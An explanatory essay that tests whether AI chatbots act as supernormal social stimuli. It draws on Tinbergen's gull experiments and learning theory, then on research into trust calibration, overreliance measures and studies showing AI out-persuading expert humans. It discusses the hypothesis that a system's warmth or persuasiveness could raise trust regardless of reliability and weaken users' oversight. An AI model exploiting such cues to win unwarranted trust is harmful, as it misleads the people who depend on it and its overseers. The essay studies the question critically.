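# AI as a supernormal social stimulus, and whether users can keep their trust in proportion

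## What a supernormal stimulus is, and how the idea was carried over to AI

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural cue for which the response evolved. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen described the effect in the mid-twentieth century. In the standard example, a newly hatched gull chick pecks faster at a painted red rod than at a model of its parent's head. Psychologists later extended the idea to people, usually citing junk food and pornography. More recently, some writers have applied it to language models (AI systems trained on text that can hold conversations), and above all to companion chatbots, which companies sell for friendship, romance or emotional support. They worry that a machine could be warmer, more attentive or more persuasive than any human being, and that people would respond to it more strongly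 than they respond to each other. People might then trust it more than its reliability warrants, including some of those responsible for noticing when it goes wrong.

How seriously to take this depends partly on what the animal experiments found, and popular retellings leave out most of it.

### What the chicks pecked at

Tinbergen (1948) argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that an innate response always depends on a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. The animal ignores the other features even when it can see them. Male sticklebacks holding a territory attacked crude fish models with a red underside much more intensely than neutral-coloured ones, and accurate shape made little difference. English robins attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a complete mounted young robin whose breast was still brown.

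Cues of this kind also add up. Male grayling butterflies, which chase passing females, chased dark, fluttering paper models more often than white, gliding ones. Painting a white, gliding model dark made it more attractive, and making it flutter worked just as well. If social cues add up in people in the same way, a chatbot with no face or voice could compensate by being attentive.

The red patch on the lower half of a parent gull's yellow bill prompts the chick to peck at it, and the parent then brings up food. An earlier researcher, Goethe, offered chicks two stuffed gull heads, one natural and one with a patch that was yellow like the rest of the bill. Tinbergen reported that two chicks pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other.

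In a 1950 study, Tinbergen and his collaborator Perdeck took this further by showing newly hatched chicks a series of slightly altered model heads and comparing the pecking, as Ross-Smith (2009) recounts in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. The chicks pecked more at models with a long, narrow bill. They responded most to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, though it looked hardly anything like a gull.

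Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical tests on this. Ross-Smith's experiments on a close relative, the lesser black-backed gull, provide better numbers. Working on an island in the Bristol Channel, she hatched eggs in an incubator so the chicks had never seen a parent, then showed each chick one model at a time and counted its pecks over 30 seconds. In one experiment, with 22 chicks about a day old, she started with a flat card model of an adult head and gave it one feature of the red rod at a time.

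| What the chick saw | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Card model of an adult head | 10.4 |
| Same head, bill as thin as the rod | 10.5 |
| Same head, bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Same head, red bill with a yellow patch | 13.9 |
| Same head, three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.9 |

The rod drew twice as many pecks as the head, and nearly all of the difference came from the stripes and the red. The effects were nearly additive: the four separate gains add up to 10.95 pecks, against 10.5 for the whole rod.

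Other comparisons found a smaller difference. With 31 chicks, the rod drew 21.7 pecks and the card head 17.1. In a third experiment, where most of the other models had three of the rod's four features, the rod drew 22.0 and the card head 20.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Ross-Smith suspects that seeing so many attractive models had raised the chicks' general level of pecking. If so, the size of the effect depends on what else the animal has just seen.

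She also varied the thickness of the rod. This gives a response gradient, a curve showing how strongly an animal responds as a cue grows weaker or stronger. As the rod got thinner, pecking rose from about 16 pecks at 12 mm to nearly 19 at 4.5 and 3 mm, then fell to about 13 at 1 mm.

Two further details complicate the textbook version. First, Ross-Smith compared the rod only with painted card, never with a live parent, and experience of live parents seems to matter. Among chicks that had spent some time in the nest, the heavier (and so older) ones tended to peck less at flat models and more at solid models and real heads. Second, it is uncertain which response the rod draws. In a 1981 experiment that Ross-Smith cites, gull chicks peeped at realistic heads but stayed relatively silent while pecking hard at rods, and the experimenters concluded that the chicks took the rods for food.

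In the other classic experiments, researchers gave brooding birds dummy eggs that varied in size, colour and markings, and recorded which ones the birds preferred. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese among the species that responded supernormally to particular sizes or colours. The favourite example in popular accounts is an oystercatcher that ignored its own eggs in favour of a plaster egg as big as itself. The education scholar Punya Mishra retells it at the start of *Irresistible by Design*, an essay on AI companions. The results for colour were subtler. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, describe tests in which herring gulls chose between two dummies on the rim of the nest. The gulls consistently preferred the lighter of two greys but did not reliably prefer pure white. Ringed plovers, whose own eggs have dark brown speckles on light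 brown, preferred dummies with black speckles on white.

### The gull data, re-examined

Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, where Tinbergen once worked, came across Tinbergen's original data sheets and models from some of the gull experiments and noticed that the published accounts did not match them. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, describes the discovery and reproduces the abstracts of the two papers that resulted.

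The experiment at issue tested the colour of the patch on the bill, not the red rod. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. In later publications he described an experiment with equal presentations that he had never carried out. A news report in *Nature*, quoted in the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009), likened the study to an anecdote that became "slightly more legendary each time its author retold the story".

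Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran both versions with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red patch more often than the rest, the chicks did not favour it. When they showed all the models equally often, the chicks did favour it, and the ranking of the others stayed the same. The extra showings had reduced the chicks' interest in red. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, though he had no experiment to support it. The replication also shows that how often an animal has met a cue can change whether that cue ranks first, which matters for any cue that people would meet every day.

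### Why a response can keep rising past the natural range

Experiments on learning partly explain why an animal would prefer something it has never encountered. If an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one, the animal often responds most strongly to a third stimulus, which differs from the unrewarded one even more than the rewarded one does. Psychologists call this peak shift. In a classic 1959 study, whose data Ghirlanda and Enquist reproduce, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres and withheld the reward at another wavelength. The closer the two wavelengths were, the further the pigeons' strongest response shifted away from the unrewarded one. Pigeons trained only on the 550-nanometre light showed no shift.

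The oldest account of this comes from the psychologists Spence and Hull. Suppose a bird gets food for pecking a disc of size 5 and nothing for pecking a disc of size 4. The reward creates a tendency to peck, with a strength of 100 at size 5, falling to 80, 40, 10 and 0 at one, two, three and four steps away. The lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back, which has the same shape but is four fifths as strong and centred on size 4. The bird's response to each size is the first tendency minus the second.

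| Size of disc | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no food) | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 5 (food) | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 6 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 7 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The bird pecks most at size 6, which it has never seen before, and pecks a third more there than at the size that brought food. If the unrewarded disc is size 2 instead, the shift disappears, because the difference is 92 at size 5 and 80 at size 6. Even when there is a shift, the response falls again at sizes 7 and 8.

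Ghirlanda and Enquist point out that adding and subtracting bell-shaped curves cannot reproduce responses to loudness or brightness, which often keep rising as the stimulus gets stronger. They instead describe each stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell in the sense organs. To compare two stimuli, they multiply the activations cell by cell, add up the products, and call the sum the overlap. A familiar stimulus that activates two cells at 0.4 each has an overlap with itself of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. A stronger stimulus that activates both cells at 0.8 has a larger overlap with the familiar one, 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. The animal's response to a stimulus depends on its overlap with what brought reward, minus its overlap with what did not.

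*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), a review of experiments on animals from insects to humans, found two kinds of response gradient. When a change only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, as a change of hue does, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus but is not much stronger there than for the familiar stimulus itself. When a change adds stimulation, the response often keeps increasing, and some novel stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than the familiar one. The review found the same patterns in learned and inherited behaviour, and no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormality.

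Natural selection shapes inherited responses much as training shapes learned ones in the laboratory. The usual reference for this argument is Staddon's *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (1975). A bird that broods pebbles or undersized, infertile eggs wastes a season, so selection acts against responding to things that are too small. But no nest ever held an egg as big as the parent, so selection could not act on responses to eggs that large, and those responses can be whatever the nervous system happens to produce. A preference that arises this way stays hidden until a person or another species supplies the stimulus. Ross-Smith's example is a frog species whose females prefer mating calls with an added suffix, which their own males never produce.

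### From birds to people

In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), the psychologist Deirdre Barrett argued that the idea applies to humans too. In The Scientist, she describes how researchers fitted runt male chickadees with pointed caps that imitated the high crests of the healthiest birds, and females lined up to mate with them. She then asks how different people are, since their instincts for food, sex and territory took shape long before modern life. Mishra summarises her examples as processed food with intensified flavours, pornography, the rapid cuts and heightened drama of television, and standards of beauty beyond natural proportions.

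Some laboratory evidence supports the general mechanism in people, at least with simple stimuli. Livesey and McLaren (2009) taught participants to sort two very similar colours into categories and then tested them on a wider range. At first the responses showed a peak shift, but later in testing they kept rising along the range. The early shift was linked to participants' inability to put the difference between the colours into words, and Livesey and McLaren suggest that people moved from judging by similarity to following a rule. If so, finding the rule did not bring the response back to the familiar colour, which is a small reason not to assume that conscious understanding restores proportion by itself.

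A mechanism for sorting colours is far from enough to explain television, and the serious objection to Barrett's extension is that it explains too much. One can redescribe almost anything people like a great deal as an exaggerated version of something their ancestors needed, and nobody keeps a list of the exaggerated products that failed. Even overeating is a doubtful example, because people may eat too much as a result of how the body regulates appetite, and not because they prefer sweeter food. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, have also given up most of Tinbergen's theory of dedicated "innate releasing mechanisms", so an account of human behaviour that relies on it needs a new basis in later work such as Ghirlanda and Enquist's. Unlike gulls, people also learn from one another what to want, and manufacturers adjust their products to buyers by trial and error, so a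 strong response to a product may owe as much to culture and marketing as to any evolved bias.

### Four tests

The idea is only useful if a candidate can fail to qualify. Four tests seem reasonable for any artificial cue.

- People or animals must already respond to the natural cue.
- The artificial cue must exaggerate the natural one along the same dimension, for example by being larger, redder or more frequent, and must not owe its pull to some unrelated attraction.
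- In a direct comparison, with price and convenience held equal, it must draw a stronger response than the real thing.
- Responding to it must cost the responder something, such as food, time, offspring or accurate beliefs.

Strictly speaking, the definition does not require a cost. The cost is what turns a curiosity into a problem.

Tinbergen's rod meets these tests less well than its fame suggests. Chicks do respond to the natural bill, but the white rings, which contributed most in Ross-Smith's experiment, have no counterpart on it. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rings worked by adding contrast. The rod was also compared with card rather than a real bill, and a chick loses very little by pecking a knitting needle for half a minute. A cuckoo chick in another bird's nest is a better example. It has a large, colourful gape and an intense begging call, which according to Ross-Smith stimulate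 the foster parents more than their own chicks do, though she notes that one study disputes this. The foster parents clearly lose by responding, since they spend the season raising another bird's chick.

Requiring a direct comparison also distinguishes supernormality from low price and easy availability. A person may spend more hours with a free chatbot that answers at three in the morning than with a friend who has a job and a family, and still find each hour with the friend more rewarding, so heavy use alone is weak evidence of supernormality. Supernormality also differs from mimicry. A mimic succeeds when the animal takes it for the real thing, whereas a supernormal cue can look very different from the original, as the red rod did from a gull. Addiction is a condition that develops in someone over repeated use, typically with craving and a loss of control. The chicks in Ross-Smith's incubator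 were hours old and had formed no such habit. A supernormal stimulus may well lead to addiction, but showing that a stimulus is supernormal does not show that anyone is addicted to it, or vice versa.

### From red rods to chatbots

The first test is the easiest for AI to pass, because people were responding socially to machines long before machines could talk well. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University ran a series of experiments with ordinary desktop computers. In one, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their rating on the same computer rated it more highly than those who used a different one, much as people soften a judgement they have to deliver face to face. The participants knew they were dealing with a machine. This finding is known as "computers are social actors". It resembles the stickleback's attack on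 a crude red-bellied model, in that a few cues are enough to trigger the response. But it gives no reason to think that people respond more strongly to a machine than to a person.

Mishra goes further and calls chatbots perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet created. The exaggerated cues he lists are unconditional positive regard, endless patience and perfect attentiveness, without the friction of real relationships. Unlike a plaster egg, the chatbot he describes also adapts to the individual user as the conversation goes on, so the exaggeration can become personal. He takes the idea of "emulated empathy", a display of feeling that may mislead users about what lies behind it, from a critique of Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play invented characters. Other writers explain users' bonds with chatbots through attachment theory, the psychology of how children bond with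 their caregivers, which does not depend on exaggerated cues.

Mishra's essay states the hypothesis well but offers little evidence for it. It doesn't compare people's responses to a chatbot with their responses to a human being, and Mishra himself says that individuals vary in how susceptible they are. His cues plausibly exaggerate natural ones, since no friend is endlessly patient, but he leaves open whether people respond to them more strongly. The cues may also lie on different kinds of dimension. Quick replies and the amount of attention may work like loudness, where more keeps drawing a stronger response. Tone, or how much a partner discloses about itself, may work more like hue, with a best value not far from the ordinary one. The overlap calculation cannot settle this, because nobody can specify the receptor cells for attentiveness. Researchers have to measure directly how people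 respond as a model becomes more sociable.

Put in order, the argument that leads from supernormal stimuli to a failure of oversight has five premises:

1. People respond socially to cues from machines.
2. AI systems can exceed human levels of those cues.
3. When they do, people respond to them more strongly than to human beings.
4. That response raises trust regardless of how reliable the system is.
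5. Users cannot correct for it.

If all five hold, oversight that depends on users' judgement fails. Oversight here means people's ability to notice that a system is going wrong and to correct, restrict or stop it.

The "response" in this argument covers several things that may vary independently. An AI system could persuade people better than a human does but comfort them less well, so each kind of response needs its own comparison with humans.

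The claim that a strong response leads to misplaced trust also needs separate support. Tinbergen described a digger wasp that hunts honeybees. It will hover beside almost any moving object of about the right size, even a stone on a thread, but it seizes only what smells of honeybee. A cue that triggers one action in a chain does not necessarily trigger the next. Similarly, a person may find a chatbot charming without taking its advice about a tax return.

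The word "regardless" also matters, because it makes the premise claim that trust stops following reliability. This is stronger than saying that charm raises trust. Suppose charm adds ten points, on a scale of a hundred, to whatever trust a user would otherwise have in a system. That user trusts too much, but still trusts a poor system less than a good one, and still loses some trust when a system makes mistakes. The extreme case might be called affective capture, an attachment so strong that the user defends, keeps or obeys the system whatever the evidence about it.

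Mishra holds that people can understand the mechanism and still respond to a chatbot's expressions of concern. Nass's participants fit that description. But people who can't suppress a feeling may still be able to correct for it, just as a judge who likes a witness can still ask for documents.

The argument depends more on some of its premises than on others. If liking a machine raised users' trust regardless of its reliability, and users could not correct for this, a machine only as likeable as a trusted colleague would do the same damage. The stimulus would not need to be supernormal, and the comparison with gulls would be irrelevant. Conversely, oversight would still work if people preferred an AI to all human company, as long as their affection did not affect whether they checked its answers. The conclusion also applies only to checks that depend on the attached user, not to a test that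 someone else scores or a shutdown that someone else decides on.

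## What it means to trust a machine the right amount

The fourth premise is that a strong social response raises trust regardless of reliability. To test it, researchers need a definition of trust that excludes liking and obedience, and some idea of how much trust would be right. Much of the later research takes both from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of work on autopilots, factory controllers and similar equipment. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on or acting on the advice.

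### Trust, reliance, persuasion and liking

Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude. That attitude shapes an intention, and circumstances help determine whether the person acts on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because setting it up takes too long.

Reliance without trust also seems to be common. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). Some of those developers presumably check every line, so using the tools doesn't mean they accept the output. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found a sharper split between trust and use in interviews with eight graduate students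 in computer science. The students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted AI but used it because it was private and always available. One called it "terrible at math" but also the only option at two in the morning. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is.

Persuasion is a change in attitude or action that a message causes, and it doesn't require trust. A voter can distrust a politician but still change their mind after checking the arithmetic in the politician's leaflet. People also rely on sources that haven't persuaded them, as when a driver follows the satnav while still believing the other road is quicker. Liking is separate from reliance too, since people may ignore tax advice from a chatbot they find charming and follow a tax program they detest. A chatbot that persuades more people isn't necessarily more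 trusted, because it may have better arguments.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See start with accidents in which people trusted automation too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 relied on the autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust, or undertrust, is trust that falls short of it.

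A related term is automation bias, which *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. People can evidently overtrust a machine, such as an autopilot, without being flattered or charmed by it. To support the supernormal hypothesis, researchers therefore have to show that social cues add to the deference that a plain machine already gets.

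Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely that trust distinguishes one level of capability from another. A person who rates their trust in every assistant between 70 and 75 out of 100, whether it is right half the time or nearly always, has poor resolution, even though that rating suits some assistants. Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a lawyer might trust a chatbot to tidy a letter but not to cite cases. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls as the system's performance changes from moment to moment.

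People who are trusting by temperament do not necessarily trust badly. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though this still needs to be investigated.

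Their framework also allows for social cues to affect trust. They argue that trust is ultimately a feeling, that feeling affects reasoning about a machine more than reasoning affects feeling, and that existing trust influences which information people look at next. Trust between people depends above all on judgements of motive, such as loyalty and goodwill. Lee and See write that machines have no such motives, but that people may attribute them to a machine that talks. A friendly assistant might therefore gain trust by seeming well-meaning, even though that is no evidence that its answers are right.

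### Following good advice and bad

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One user follows it on 80 questions picked at random, which on average means following 64 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. Another follows 76 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. Both rely on it 80% of the time, which matches its reliability, so both look well calibrated overall. But only the second user's trust has any resolution, because that user is more likely to follow an answer when it is correct than when it is wrong.

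Two rates bring out the difference. The first user follows 80% of the correct advice and 80% of the wrong advice, the second 95% and 20%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how ready they are to report it, turns these rates into two quantities. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice from AI:

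- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice.
- The criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], is the general readiness to accept advice. Negative values mean that the user accepts easily, positive values that the user resists.

H is the share of correct advice that the user follows, and F is the share of wrong advice that the user follows. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64.

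The first two rows of the table show the two users. The other rows show the selective user after two hypothetical changes, one to the criterion and one to sensitivity, with counts rounded to whole answers.

| User | Correct answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows at random | 64 | 16 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Selective | 76 | 4 | 2.49 | −0.40 |
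| Selective, looser criterion | 79 | 7 | 2.49 | −0.90 |
| Selective, lower sensitivity | 70 | 7 | 1.49 | −0.40 |

The supernormal hypothesis predicts that social cues will loosen the criterion, lower sensitivity, or both. Either change raises the number of wrong answers this user accepts from four to about seven, so an experiment that counts only accepted errors cannot distinguish them. The total number of accepted answers would also be misleading. It rises from 80 to 86 when the criterion loosens but drops to 77 when sensitivity falls, even though the user has become worse at choosing which to accept.

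The two outcomes differ in how much of the fourth premise they support. If charm adds a fixed amount to everyone's trust, it loosens their criterion, whereas trust that no longer follows reliability reflects a loss of sensitivity. Affective capture would combine near-zero sensitivity with a criterion so loose that users trust almost anything.

Accepting an AI's answers more readily may also lead users to check them less, which would leave users with less to go on in telling a good answer from a bad one. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that participants who trusted the AI more made less use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." The correlation was modest, at −0.29, and does not establish which came first.

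The same split applies to people whose job is to catch errors. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat the error as the signal. Sensitivity is then how well an overseer detects errors, and response bias is how readily the overseer reports one, given the evidence. An overseer who is fond of a system might see its mistakes clearly and still hesitate to report them. Sometimes an overseer has nothing on the screen to judge. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes responding to an alarm from feeling safe while the alarm is silent, and notes that different factors affect the two.

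### Why trust questionnaires cannot settle it

The hypothesis concerns both how far people trust a system and how far the system deserves that trust, but asking people how far they trust it measures only the first. A higher score after a friendly conversation could mean that the user will now accept anything, or that the user has correctly recognized a good assistant. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people's reliance is appropriate.

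Ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Show me the evidence*, trust scores correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national-security decisions, found that how often people switched to an algorithm's answer did not rise linearly with their general trust in AI, so the same gain in score can mean different changes in behaviour. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then neglected the automated ones more often.

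Some evidence does link questionnaire ratings to behavior. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that reported trust correlated positively with accepting wrong advice (0.50 to 0.78) and negatively with rejecting correct advice (−0.74 to −0.90). These figures come from grouping interactions by trust level and comparing the groups, which hides the variation between individuals. Even at face value, a shift in criterion would produce the same pattern, because people would accept more advice, right or wrong, as their trust rose. Ratings may therefore be useful for tracking the criterion without measuring sensitivity.

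The choice of questions also matters. Among the kinds of trust that *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, so a scale that mixes competence with friendliness could show a change in trust without any change in behaviour. People can report only what they notice. In a May 2026 poll of US adults by Rainie and Anderson, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), 39% of language model users said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. The 22% would not include people who were manipulated without noticing.

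### Undertrust

People can trust AI too little as well as too much. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When the AI was right and a person had initially disagreed with it, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. In signal detection terms, those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63, which means that on average these people resisted advice and were poor at telling good advice from bad.

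Resisting the AI made people less accurate. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person in about 34, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. At the rates above, people ended up with the right answer in 17 or 18 of the 34. They would have been right in about 21 if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

A friendly manner that loosened these people's criterion could therefore have made them more accurate, so a looser criterion is not in itself evidence of harm. Whether it does harm depends on how loose the user's criterion was to begin with and how often the AI is right. However, these rates cover only cases where the person's own answer differed from the AI's, while the worked example counted all advice. People who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer of their own, and they may start from a much looser criterion.

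### When users cannot see how reliable a system is

All these measures assume that the user can tell good advice from bad. Someone asking about an unfamiliar drug interaction may be unable to. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the overseer's ability to detect the relevant cues as its first precondition for monitoring. If there are no cues, it seems unfair to call the user badly calibrated, and calibration may be the wrong goal.

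Matching reliance to the system's reliability can be the wrong goal. Suppose the random follower in the worked example would get half the questions right unaided. Following the assistant on 80 questions yields 64 right answers, and answering the other 20 alone yields 10 more, for a total of 74. Following it every time would yield 80. This user would do best to follow the assistant every time, even while correctly believing that it is 80% reliable. A user who could get 90 right alone would do best to ignore it.

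*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a fairer standard, which compares what people do with the best choice they could make given the information they have. By that standard, accepting a wrong answer is not a mistake in judgement if the user had no sign that it was wrong.

This objection doesn't defeat the supernormal hypothesis, because testing it doesn't require knowing the right level of trust. An experimenter can give two groups identical answers, one in a plain style and the other in a warm one. If warmth is unrelated to whether an answer is correct, any difference in how often the groups follow the answers is a response to something irrelevant. The objection is a bigger problem for oversight. A user who cannot spot errors would be a poor check on a cold system too, and removing the warmth would not provide the missing information.

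### Measuring overreliance on language models

Most of the older measures come from experiments in which an AI recommends one of two labels. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe three of them:

- Agreement is how often the user's final answer matches the AI's.
- Switch fraction is how often users abandon their first answer for the AI's.
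- Weight of advice is how far they move towards it, so that someone who estimates 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

Agreement with the AI is the weakest measure of reliance, because it counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. The usual definition of overreliance has a similar flaw. Raees and Papangelis point out that it includes cases where the user and the AI start with the same wrong answer and the user keeps it, even though the advice changed nothing. A newer approach, found in 10 of their 22 studies, uses only cases where the user and the AI disagree at first. It measures how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

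That comparison requires a first answer, which conversations with language models often lack. A user may take the structure of an essay from a chatbot, reject one of its claims and rewrite the rest over ten exchanges, without accepting the advice at any single point. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, whether its early suggestions anchor later decisions, and how often users click on sources. They also suggest planting errors in controlled studies, which would provide the two rates needed for the signal-detection split.

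Personal advice is harder still because it may have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by their outcomes, if necessary days or weeks later. They would count it as overreliance when someone relied on the model and did not get the result they wanted. This confuses bad luck with bad judgement, because a person can follow sensible advice about a job interview and still not get the job.

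The model's behaviour also affects how much damage a given level of reliance does. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) multiplied how often people relied on confidently worded answers (about 65% on average) by how often each model was confident and wrong. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study but now an old one. A more accurate model can lower that figure even if its users get no better at spotting errors. They may even get worse at it because, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, a more capable system's remaining errors are more convincing.

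Other researchers study how people behave during a conversation. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that measures based on the final answer cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance, and looks for signs of each in the exchange. Records of real conversations avoid the artificiality of the laboratory, where 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies tested novices. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) acknowledges that such records show what users type next and largely miss what they believe or later decide. A user who types nothing after a wrong answer may have accepted it or checked it elsewhere.

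## Whether AI persuades better than people do

Persuasion allows a fairly direct test of the third premise, that people respond more strongly to AI than to one another. Experimenters can give a human and an AI the same topic, time limit and kind of listener, then measure how far the listeners' opinions move. Until recently, humans and AI performed roughly equally in such comparisons. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues that pooled seven studies and found no significant difference between language models and humans. Newer models are more persuasive than humans in live conversation.

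### Against champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who persuade for sport or for a living. The team, from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, and registered its main analyses in advance. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, texted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Participants were not told whether their randomly assigned persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

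The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. Besides ordinary online workers, they recruited the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned a bonus based on how they did against the AI. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group, except the ordinary workers, won £1,000.

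| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, compared with control (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's average shift was about 13 points, roughly one and a half times the debaters' average. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best of them reached only 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments. The AI was ahead on all ten issues. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those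 who knew less).

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, though slightly more people also gave something. Linch fairly objects that gifts this small may be weak evidence about serious donations, although the canvassers were also asking for these small sums.

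Most of the change in opinion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. Still, the remaining 1.9 points make it unlikely that participants had only told the experimenters what they wanted to hear.

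### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, which averaged 54 words, while the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to eliminate them by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the AI.

First, 43 of the human debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They used a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place at any point. Afterwards, they wrote slightly longer messages and made more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, their deficit fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

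The researchers then slowed the AI down by limiting it to about 50 words a reply and making it wait about 92 seconds before each one. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. The slowed AI kept people talking for as many turns as the fast one, so the fast AI had not won by holding their attention for longer.

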